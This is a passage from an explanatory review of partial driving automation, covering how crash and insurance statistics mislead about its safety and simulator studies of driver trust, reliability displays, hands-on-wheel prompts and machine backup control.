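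The car's data can change the account of whether the driver or the system was in control. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the driver had overridden the system in a crash in Texas in June, so it would be wrong to count that crash as one in which the system was driving. An override does not establish the cause, because a driver may override a system by mistake or to correct an error it has just made.

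Drivers can also be mistaken about whether the car is steering. NHTSA studied 55 of the accidental switch-offs in detail. The driver had nudged the wheel hard enough to cancel the automated steering, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases, it crashed within five seconds. A driver in such a crash might truthfully say they believed Autopilot was on.

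Drivers' memories of whether they were paying attention are also unreliable. The Ford driver in San Antonio told the company that he was "definitely paying attention to the road" and did not recall any alerts. Without the camera data, investigators might have concluded that he had watched the road but had not seen an unlit car.

Outsiders can seldom check such details. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents in NHTSA's public file on Full Self-Driving and visibility were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also draws on redacted federal records. Those records list a system as engaged, but that doesn't establish what the system did or whether the driver could have prevented the crash.

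### Makers' crash rates

To learn whether a system makes driving safer, we need to know how far people drove with it as well as how often they crashed. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.29 million miles driven without it. Tesla put the American average at about one for every 670,000 miles. By these figures, a Tesla on Autopilot crashes less than a tenth as often as the average car.

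Much of the gap may come from different definitions of a crash. NHTSA notes that Tesla's rates typically include only crashes in which an airbag or a similar device went off, and just 18% of crashes reported to American police set off an airbag. If the national average counts every crash reported to the police, the comparable figure would be about one airbag crash for every 3.7 million miles, which would cut Autopilot's advantage from more than tenfold to about twofold. The same correction would imply that manually driven Teslas crash nearly three times as often as the average car, which is hard to believe and suggests that the two measures still aren't comparable.

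Tesla also misses some crashes. Its cars report crashes over the mobile network, and a report does not get through if there is no signal or the impact breaks the antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes, some of them severe, that Tesla had not learned of through these reports. Comparisons with other makers are also difficult, because most of them learn of a crash only when a customer reports it and so may miss far more.

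Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven by hand controls for the cars' age and equipment, but not for the roads they are driven on. Suppose a car crashes once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not the automation is on. If 90% of automated miles but only 40% of manual miles are on motorways, the car will crash once every 3.1 million miles with automation and once every 1.4 million without, so the automation will appear to more than halve the crash rate even though it has no effect.

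Drivers who use the system most may also be older, live in quieter places or commute at calmer times of day than other drivers. They may switch the system off when it starts to snow, so the most dangerous miles count as manual driving.

Crash statistics also depend on how crashes that follow a takeover are counted. If a maker counted only crashes with the automation still on at impact, it would leave out all 55 of NHTSA's crashes involving an accidental switch-off, along with every crash in which the driver took the wheel too late. In its July letter, NHTSA counts any crash in which the system was on at some point in the preceding 15 seconds. That includes late takeovers, but also some crashes in which the driver had been fully in control for ten seconds.

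### Insurance claims

Insurers' data avoid some of these problems. Claims do not depend on a working antenna, they cover minor damage as well as serious crashes, and analysts can use them to compare cars of the same model and year with and without an optional feature. Studies of Nissan and BMW models published in 2024 by IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by automatic emergency braking and similar features.

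Insurance claims data show whether a car has partial automation but not whether it was on, so finding no difference in claims does not show that the system has no effect. Suppose owners use it on roads that account for 10% of their claims. If it halved the crashes there, total claims would fall by only 5%. Analysts would need roughly 6,000 claims from cars with the system and as many from cars without it to detect this difference reliably. A system that doubled crashes while in use would raise total claims by 10%, which would also be easy to miss in a smaller study.

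People who pay extra for driver assistance may also differ from people who don't. Even a perfect comparison of cars with and without it would measure the effect of having partial automation, not the effect of its reliability.

### From single crashes to total deaths

The investigations show that people have died because drivers relied on a car to monitor the road when it could not, but not whether a more reliable car would have led to more deaths or fewer. In the equation C = F × m, investigators see some of the crashes, C, and have to guess at the rest, including the number of failures, F, and the probability that a driver misses one, m. The 211 frontal crashes could have come from 300 failures, of which drivers missed about 70%, or from 21,100, of which they missed 1%. Drivers who braked in time left no crash to investigate, so the 82% who braked late or not at all is not an estimate of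 m.

For the same reason, investigators can find inattentive drivers in many crashes without learning much about how dangerous a system is. When a partially automated car hits something that was visible for ten seconds, both the car and the driver must have failed, whether the fleet has ten such crashes a year or ten thousand.

Comparing successive versions of the same software would come closer to an answer. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, and for the software version in each crash in poor visibility. Analysts could use these data to see roughly whether such crashes became rarer as the software changed. As with the Volvos lent to commuters, though, an update may change the car's alerts as well as how it drives.

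Deaths are harder to compare because there are so few of them. If one version had ten fatal crashes and its successor had five over the same distance, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if the two versions were equally safe.

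## Trials of ways to match trust to reliability and keep drivers attentive

Crash investigators have repeatedly found that drivers relied on a car to watch the road when it could not. Researchers have tried to prevent this by telling drivers beforehand what the car can't handle, showing them how reliable it is from moment to moment, and prompting them to look up. A more radical idea is to have the person drive and the car intervene when needed. These remedies can change how much drivers trust the car, where they look, or whether they crash when it fails. Few experiments have measured crashes, though only a change in that outcome prevents injuries.

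### Right on average, wrong at one junction

In 2004, Lee and See, whose definition of trust most researchers use, used three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is the overall match between trust and what the machine can do. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in that capability. If a car handles 999 bends in 1,000 on a dry road but only 900 in heavy snow, a driver who trusts it almost as much in snow has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. A driver might trust a car's lane-keeping but not its braking, or trust both less on an evening when dirt covers the sensors.

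The overall match can be perfect even when the other two are poor. Suppose a commuter's route has 100 junctions. The car never fails at 99 of them, but it fails once in 500 crossings at the last, where a wall hides approaching lorries. Its average failure rate across all the junctions is therefore one in 50,000 crossings. A commuter who expects that rate at every junction is right on average but underestimates the risk at the walled junction a hundredfold. Someone who crosses it twice every working day has about a 78% chance of seeing no failure there in the first three months.

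Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, found a similar pattern among people using an automated car for the first time. Three engineers developing a small self-driving car for a Dutch university campus rated drawings of nine traffic scenes from 1 to 5 for how reliably the car would handle them. Then 62 students and staff rode towards the same scenes in a simulator. The simulation paused as each scene came into view, and participants used a 1 to 5 scale to rate how sure they were that the car could handle it.

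| Scene | Participants' trust (median) | Engineers' reliability rating (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with a crossing lorry | 4 | 3 |
| Hill hiding oncoming traffic | 5 | 4 |
| Stationary bus | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 |
| Each of the other four scenes | 4 | 4 |

Averaged over the nine scenes, these ratings are almost identical, at 3.8 for the participants and 3.9 for the engineers. But the participants overrated the car at the junction, the scene where the engineers thought it least reliable. Most participants expected the car to cross safely, and many cited its sensors. The engineers doubted it would detect the lorry.

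Nobody yet knew how reliable the car was, so the engineers could have been wrong. There were only three of them, and they did not always agree. The spread of their ratings for the roundabout, one of the four scenes that seem to match, implies that one engineer rated it 1 and another 5.

The participants' general trust in automated cars rose slightly over the session, from 4.1 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the simulation stopped each time before the car faced anything difficult. Smooth driving on empty streets seems to have been enough to raise their trust. If owners respond the same way, uneventful driving will make them more confident in the car's ability to handle junctions, even though that driving has not tested it.

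### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking drivers to rate it, tracking their eyes, or recording when they use the automation and when they take over. Questionnaires measure the attitude most directly, but researchers often have to stop the simulator to give them. Some researchers instead ask a single question aloud while the car is moving. They can then follow trust from minute to minute, but the answers are less precise and don't include the driver's reasons. In their 2023 review, Walker and colleagues advise using single questions only when there is no alternative.

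Gaze and use of the automation are more objective measures of trust, but other things affect them too. A driver may look up because traffic is heavy, or may doubt the automation but leave it on because a child in the back needs attention. The review therefore recommends combining several kinds of measure, and repeating them because trust changes during a drive.

The measures agree best when conditions change dramatically. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulated motorway drives, heavy rain, slight swerves and money at stake lowered average trust from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7. The share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet fell from 42% to 27%, and they took control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3. The evidence conflicts for smaller differences. Ebinger and colleagues list several studies in which people who trusted the car more monitored it less, and others that found no such link.

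The three kinds of evidence conflict in an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, described by Walker and colleagues. Some drivers saw a row of seven bars showing how able the car was to keep driving itself in poor visibility. They trusted the car less than drivers without the bars, which suggests more caution, but also looked at the road less, which suggests the opposite. They took back control faster when they had to. The eye-tracking data alone would have suggested that the bars made driving more dangerous.

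The measured effect of a failure also depends on when researchers ask about trust. Researchers who asked people after they had used a machine found that late failures reduced trust more than early ones, perhaps because they were fresh in people's minds. Others, who added up changes in trust during use, found that early failures reduced it more. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that those sessions ended before late failures could have their full effect. In their own experiment, they compared ratings just before and just after a failure. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant.

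### How trust recovers after a failure

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University, published in 2019, tracked people's trust during their first drive in a car with conditional automation (Level 3). In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway and overtook slower traffic seven times. For about half of them, the automation malfunctioned midway, and the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road by itself.

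Among people who had no malfunction, trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 out of 7 over the drive. Among those who had one, it fell from 5.7 to 5.1 after the malfunction but returned to 5.7 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. By the last overtaking manoeuvre it had reached 6.0, slightly but not significantly higher than in the group with no malfunction.

Trust also dipped briefly after a takeover request early in the drive. After another request near the end, trust kept falling in both groups. The researchers took only one more rating, so they could not tell whether trust would have recovered. Repeated requests may lower trust for longer than a single request does, though other research has found no permanent loss.

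Trust also recovered after the two more alarming swerves into the next lane that Ebinger and colleagues staged. The participants had no information about the system's limits. Twenty of them experienced the swerves early in the drive, which left time to measure how their trust recovered. It was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve and fully recovered within minutes. By the end of the drive, they were watching the road no more than at the start.

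Ebinger and colleagues treat slow recovery of trust as a problem, because a driver who distrusts a car that works again loses the benefit of it. They want displays or tutoring systems to help drivers regain an appropriate level of trust. For someone worried about the next failure, fast recovery is the greater concern, because two serious errors within a few minutes made drivers more attentive for only a short time.

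However, drivers can be right to regain trust after a failure. Suppose a car fails on average once every 20,000 km, and a driver meets the first failure after 1,000 km. If the driver divides distance by failures, they will estimate one failure every 1,000 km, which is far too pessimistic. After another 19,000 km without a failure, the same calculation gives the correct rate of one every 20,000 km. The driver's trust is then well calibrated overall, and they again have little reason to expect a failure on any particular day.

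A single failure could teach a driver that the car has trouble in particular conditions, such as where lane markings run out, which is more useful than a lower estimate of its overall reliability. The driver could then watch closely on those roads and trust the car as before on others. But one failure seldom reveals its cause, and a driver who guesses wrongly will watch in the wrong places. Neither experiment later repeated the circumstances of the failure to see whether drivers looked up.

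The consequences of a failure also matter. In Ulm, the malfunctioning car parked itself safely, so people could reasonably conclude that even its failures were harmless. A driver who has learned that may be less prepared for a silent failure than one who has never seen a failure. On the Volvo test track, drivers who had already felt the car drift out of its lane were no better at avoiding the rubbish bag.

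### Information before the drive

The second Ulm experiment tested whether explaining a possible malfunction beforehand would change its effect. The 47 participants played Angry Birds while the car drove. The researchers told about half of them that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop as a precaution. These participants also experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

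The explanation did not significantly lower trust before the drive. When the malfunction occurred, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 among the 11 people who had not received the explanation, then recovered. Among the 12 who had, it fell only from 5.8 to 5.7. The researchers conclude that people can hear about a system's faults without being put off, and that a failure they expect does not undermine their trust.

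The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers tested the fall in trust in each group separately but do not report comparing the two falls, and with a dozen people in each group the difference might not have been significant. The explanation probably mattered more than the practice stop, because everyone in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction. They did not hear the reason for it, and trust still fell among those who met another.

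It is also unclear whether steadier trust is safer. If the explanation had helped people understand the car more accurately, they should perhaps have trusted it less near white lorries and the same as before elsewhere. A general trust score cannot show whether this happened. The researchers did not measure gaze or test whether drivers could handle a silent failure, so the explanation may only have reassured people. The finding does show that a maker can be candid about a fault without losing customers' trust, so fear of losing that trust is not a good reason to leave the fault out of the manual.

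Körber, Baseler and Bengler found that an introduction that raised drivers' trust led to more collisions. This result is stronger evidence against overselling a car than for relying on warnings about its limits. Of the Volvo drivers, 28% crashed even though their instructions said they might have to act and they were reminded to watch the road.

Advance information clearly affects drivers' trust, and information that overstates what the car can do can make outcomes worse. There is much less evidence that accurate information improves them. Accurate information costs almost nothing to provide, but drivers tend to forget limits they never meet. A manual that names the situations in which the car fails at least gives drivers a chance to recognise one.

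### Displays that show reliability as it changes

A car can remind drivers of its limits when they matter. A reliability display continuously shows how likely the automation is to cope, so drivers can see a problem developing instead of hearing a single takeover request. If the display works, it should improve the resolution and specificity of drivers' trust, because they can trust the automation less in fog and more again when the fog clears.

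Kunze and colleagues found this kind of change in an experiment that Walker and colleagues also describe. In low visibility, drivers who received continuous feedback on the automation's performance trusted it less, watched the road more and did less of their other task than drivers who did not. Helldin's drivers also reported less trust, but they watched the road less. Perhaps they watched the bars instead, or felt free to look away until the bars dropped.

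Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared a reliability display with a takeover request in a simulator at the University of Toronto. The automated steering failed either at an intersection, which drivers could see coming, or on a straight road, where nothing outside the car indicated a failure. Each driver also had a task on a tablet. The takeover request appeared six seconds before the failure. The reliability shown on the display began to fall 26 seconds before the failure, and the display sounded an alert at about the same time as the request.

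Drivers with the reliability display took control sooner than drivers with the request, by 1.8 seconds at intersections and 2.2 seconds on straight roads. They also steered more smoothly at intersections, but the difference was not clear on straight roads. Both groups put their hands on the wheel at about the same time. Hopkins suggests that the sound prompted them to do so, and that drivers with the display felt less comfortable leaving the automation on once they had seen the reliability level fall.

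The earlier warning, rather than the display of reliability, may explain most of the difference. The display gave drivers 20 seconds more notice, of which they used about two. A plain request 26 seconds before the failure might have worked as well. To test this, an experiment would have to give both groups the same amount of warning, but show one group the changing reliability level and the other only a message.

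Compared with having no display, both designs made drivers take over sooner and control the car better afterwards. Both also raised trust by similar amounts, about 0.5 to 0.9 points. This increase and the apparently opposite findings of Helldin and Kunze may both be appropriate. Hopkins's displays announced every failure, so the car and warning together deserved more trust than the car alone. Helldin and Kunze showed drivers that the car was having difficulty, which was a reason to trust it less.

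Hopkins recorded eye movements but did not analyse them. On straight roads, drivers with either display used the tablet less in the half minute before the failure. At intersections, neither display significantly reduced tablet use, perhaps because drivers could already see the junction ahead.

The more serious limitation is that a car can only display uncertainty that its software detects. The reliability level on Hopkins's display always fell before a failure, but if a real car's sensors miss a stopped lorry, its display may show full reliability until the impact. A driver who has learned to look up only when the level drops would then be worse off than one without a display. Engineers can make this less likely by having the display respond to rain, low sun or the type of road, even when the sensors detect no problem. But the display would then often show low reliability when nothing goes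 wrong, and drivers might come to ignore it.

### Prompts and hands on the wheel

A car can prompt drivers to pay attention without detecting its own limits. When a driver monitoring system detects that the driver has looked away or let go of the wheel, the car responds with a light or a sound, and can eventually withdraw the assistance. Some Volvo drivers still waited for the car to act despite such prompts, and drivers of the borrowed Teslas learned how little they had to do to end a prompt.

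Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested whether holding the wheel helps. They used a desktop driving simulator with 91 university students and excluded two from the analysis. Everyone also had to remember and enter numbers on a laptop beside the screen. Each drive lasted less than three minutes, with a fallen tree appearing in the lane after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The automation did not detect either obstacle.

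Of the 26 people who supervised partial automation (Level 2), half had to keep a hand on the wheel. Two of these 13 failed to respond to the tree, compared with 10 of the 13 who had their hands off the wheel. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups looked away from the road about three-quarters of the time, so gaze does not explain it. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds drivers that steering is their job.

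The advantage had gone by the time the motorcycle appeared, when two people in each group failed to respond. It presumably disappeared because the drivers with their hands off had just watched the car drive through a tree. People rarely learn so much from one failure, but in this case the next hazard came only a minute later.

Holding the wheel made little difference on the Volvo test track, where drivers had spent half an hour getting used to the car's steering. The students had driven for only a minute, and some of those with their hands off the wheel may not have realised they could intervene. Holding the wheel may therefore help most when drivers are unsure whether they or the car should act, and less when they have become convinced that the car will act.

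Some prompts could interrupt the distraction itself. Ebinger and colleagues noticed that their participants had to pause YouTube by hand before or after dealing with a swerve, which made it harder to respond. They suggest that in-car videos pause automatically when the driver needs to respond. They did not test this, and it would not help if the car failed to detect the problem or the driver was watching on a phone.

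### A person who drives and a machine that backs up

People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, so Cabrall and colleagues' main idea was to have the machine, which does not get bored, watch the driver instead. In their backup arrangement, 51 of the students drove by hand while a camera tracked their eyes. If a driver looked away for too long, the automation took over steering and slowed the car. It returned control once the driver was attentive again.

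For about half of these drivers, looking away was enough to trigger the backup. For the rest, the car also had to be about to leave the road or hit something. Another 12 students drove without automation.

| Arrangement | Drivers | Time classed as distracted | Obstacles with no attempt to avoid them | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off | 13 | 76% | 12 of 26 | Not reported |
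| Supervising, hand on the wheel | 13 | 74% | 4 of 26 | Not reported |
| Driving, backup when eyes leave the road | 26 | 52% | 0 of 52 | 12 of 52 |
| Driving, backup only if there is also danger | 25 | 56% | 3 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Driving by hand | 12 | 53% | Not reported | 0 of 24 |

Drivers with a backup were visually distracted about as much as people driving by hand, and much less than those who supervised. Cabrall and colleagues also emphasise that supervisors failed to respond to 31% of the obstacles, while drivers with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid only 3%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers judged supervisors by whether they steered or braked, but judged drivers with a backup by an experimenter's observations of those who crashed.

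The collision results are much less encouraging. Drivers with a backup hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, while people driving by hand hit none of 24. Cabrall and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to the way the prototype worked. In 19 of them, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control from the automation. In another 18, the system malfunctioned, for example by leaving a distracted driver in charge.

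A programming error probably contributed. The researchers had meant the backup to return control after the driver had looked at the road for two seconds, but it waited for four. When the driver's gaze alone triggered the backup, a driver who looked up just as the motorcycle appeared, about two seconds away, could not have regained control in time. The automation had not detected the motorcycle, so neither it nor the driver could avoid it during those two seconds. Because shutting out an attentive driver can turn a near miss into a crash, a production version would need to let the driver override the backup at once by steering or braking.

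The backup was less intrusive when it took over only if there was danger as well as distraction. It controlled the car for 17% of the time, compared with 56% when it responded to the driver's eyes alone. Drivers who could see when the backup was active rated their satisfaction at 6.3 out of 10 instead of 3.9. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the less intrusive version did not reduce safety, because drivers spent no more time off the road. But drivers with this version hit two-thirds of the obstacles, compared with about a quarter for drivers with the other version. The malfunctions make it impossible to say how large this gap would be with a working system, but the experiment does not show that the two versions are equally safe.

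The backup could also make drivers look away more, if they know that the car will step in when they do. Cabrall and colleagues therefore hid the backup from half the drivers, who thought they were driving an ordinary car. These drivers were distracted 55% of the time, compared with 53% for those who could see when the backup was active, so hiding it made no measurable difference. But three minutes is too short for people to learn to depend on a backup. It would also be hard to hide one from owners for long, because they would feel the car steer and would have read about the feature before buying the car.

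The experiment did not measure trust. It suggests that having people do the driving keeps their eyes on the road, and it also shows what can go wrong when a machine takes control from them. Automatic emergency braking, a simpler form of backup that is already common, leaves the person to drive and acts only when a collision is close. Insurers' data have shown little convincing benefit from adding partial automation to it.

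### Keep the driver engaged, or stop depending on the driver

Designers can try to make drivers better at catching failures, or leave fewer failures for them to catch. In the equation C = F × m, the first approach lowers m, the share of failures that drivers miss, and the second lowers F, the number of failures that need a driver to respond. In a hypothetical example, a car has 20 such failures per million kilometres and its driver misses 28% of them, which causes 5.6 crashes. Halving the share missed would cut crashes to 2.8. So would enabling the car to brake or stop safely by itself in half the cases, as long as the driver did not become less attentive as a result.

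When engineers can take the second approach far enough, it limits crashes however inattentive the driver is, which no prompt or display does. But better attention can help with hazards the engineers did not foresee.

Keeping drivers engaged is also possible with the cars now on sale, and most of the equipment is cheap, but it makes driving less comfortable. People buy these systems to relax, and they have little reason to switch one on if they must keep a hand on the wheel and glance at the road every few seconds. Drivers with Cabrall and colleagues' backup reported more effort and less success in keeping up their speed than drivers who supervised the automation. If the requirements are too annoying, some owners will look for ways to cheat the monitor and others will drive by hand. Those who drive by hand will lose some comfort but may be no less safe.

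To avoid relying on a quick response from the driver, a car must either handle an emergency itself or give the driver plenty of time to take over. Silent failures caused crashes on the test track, but there were none when the car asked the driver to take over at least nine seconds ahead. Walker and colleagues report that many specialists think even a car with conditional automation must be able to bring itself to a safe state if the driver does not respond. But a car that stops in a fast lane is a hazard to everyone behind it, so it may have to change lanes and find a hard shoulder while part of its system is not working.

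To promise enough warning, a maker has to restrict the system to roads, speeds and weather in which the car can reliably detect its own limits, as Mercedes did with Drive Pilot. A less restricted partial system looks more impressive and is useful on far more trips because it leaves the hardest failures to the driver.

The two approaches conflict when a carmaker improves a system that still needs a driver, because the driver then has less reason to watch but must still respond quickly when the system fails. Until cars no longer need drivers, carmakers have to choose how much of the driving to leave to them. Automating only the emergency response and leaving the steering to the driver keeps the driver involved but gives up most of the comfort of automation.

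Current rules for partial automation mostly aim to keep the driver engaged. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024 in countries that apply it, requires cars with these systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn with increasing urgency if not, and stop if the driver never responds. Euro NCAP, which publishes European safety ratings, cannot compel carmakers, but its 2026 protocol awards points for tracking the driver's eyes and head and for adapting the car's warnings or emergency systems to a distracted driver. Such adaptation is a modest version of the backup idea. Inspectors can easily test how soon a car responds when the driver looks away, but it is much harder to test whether a driver who is looking at the road will act when the car does not.
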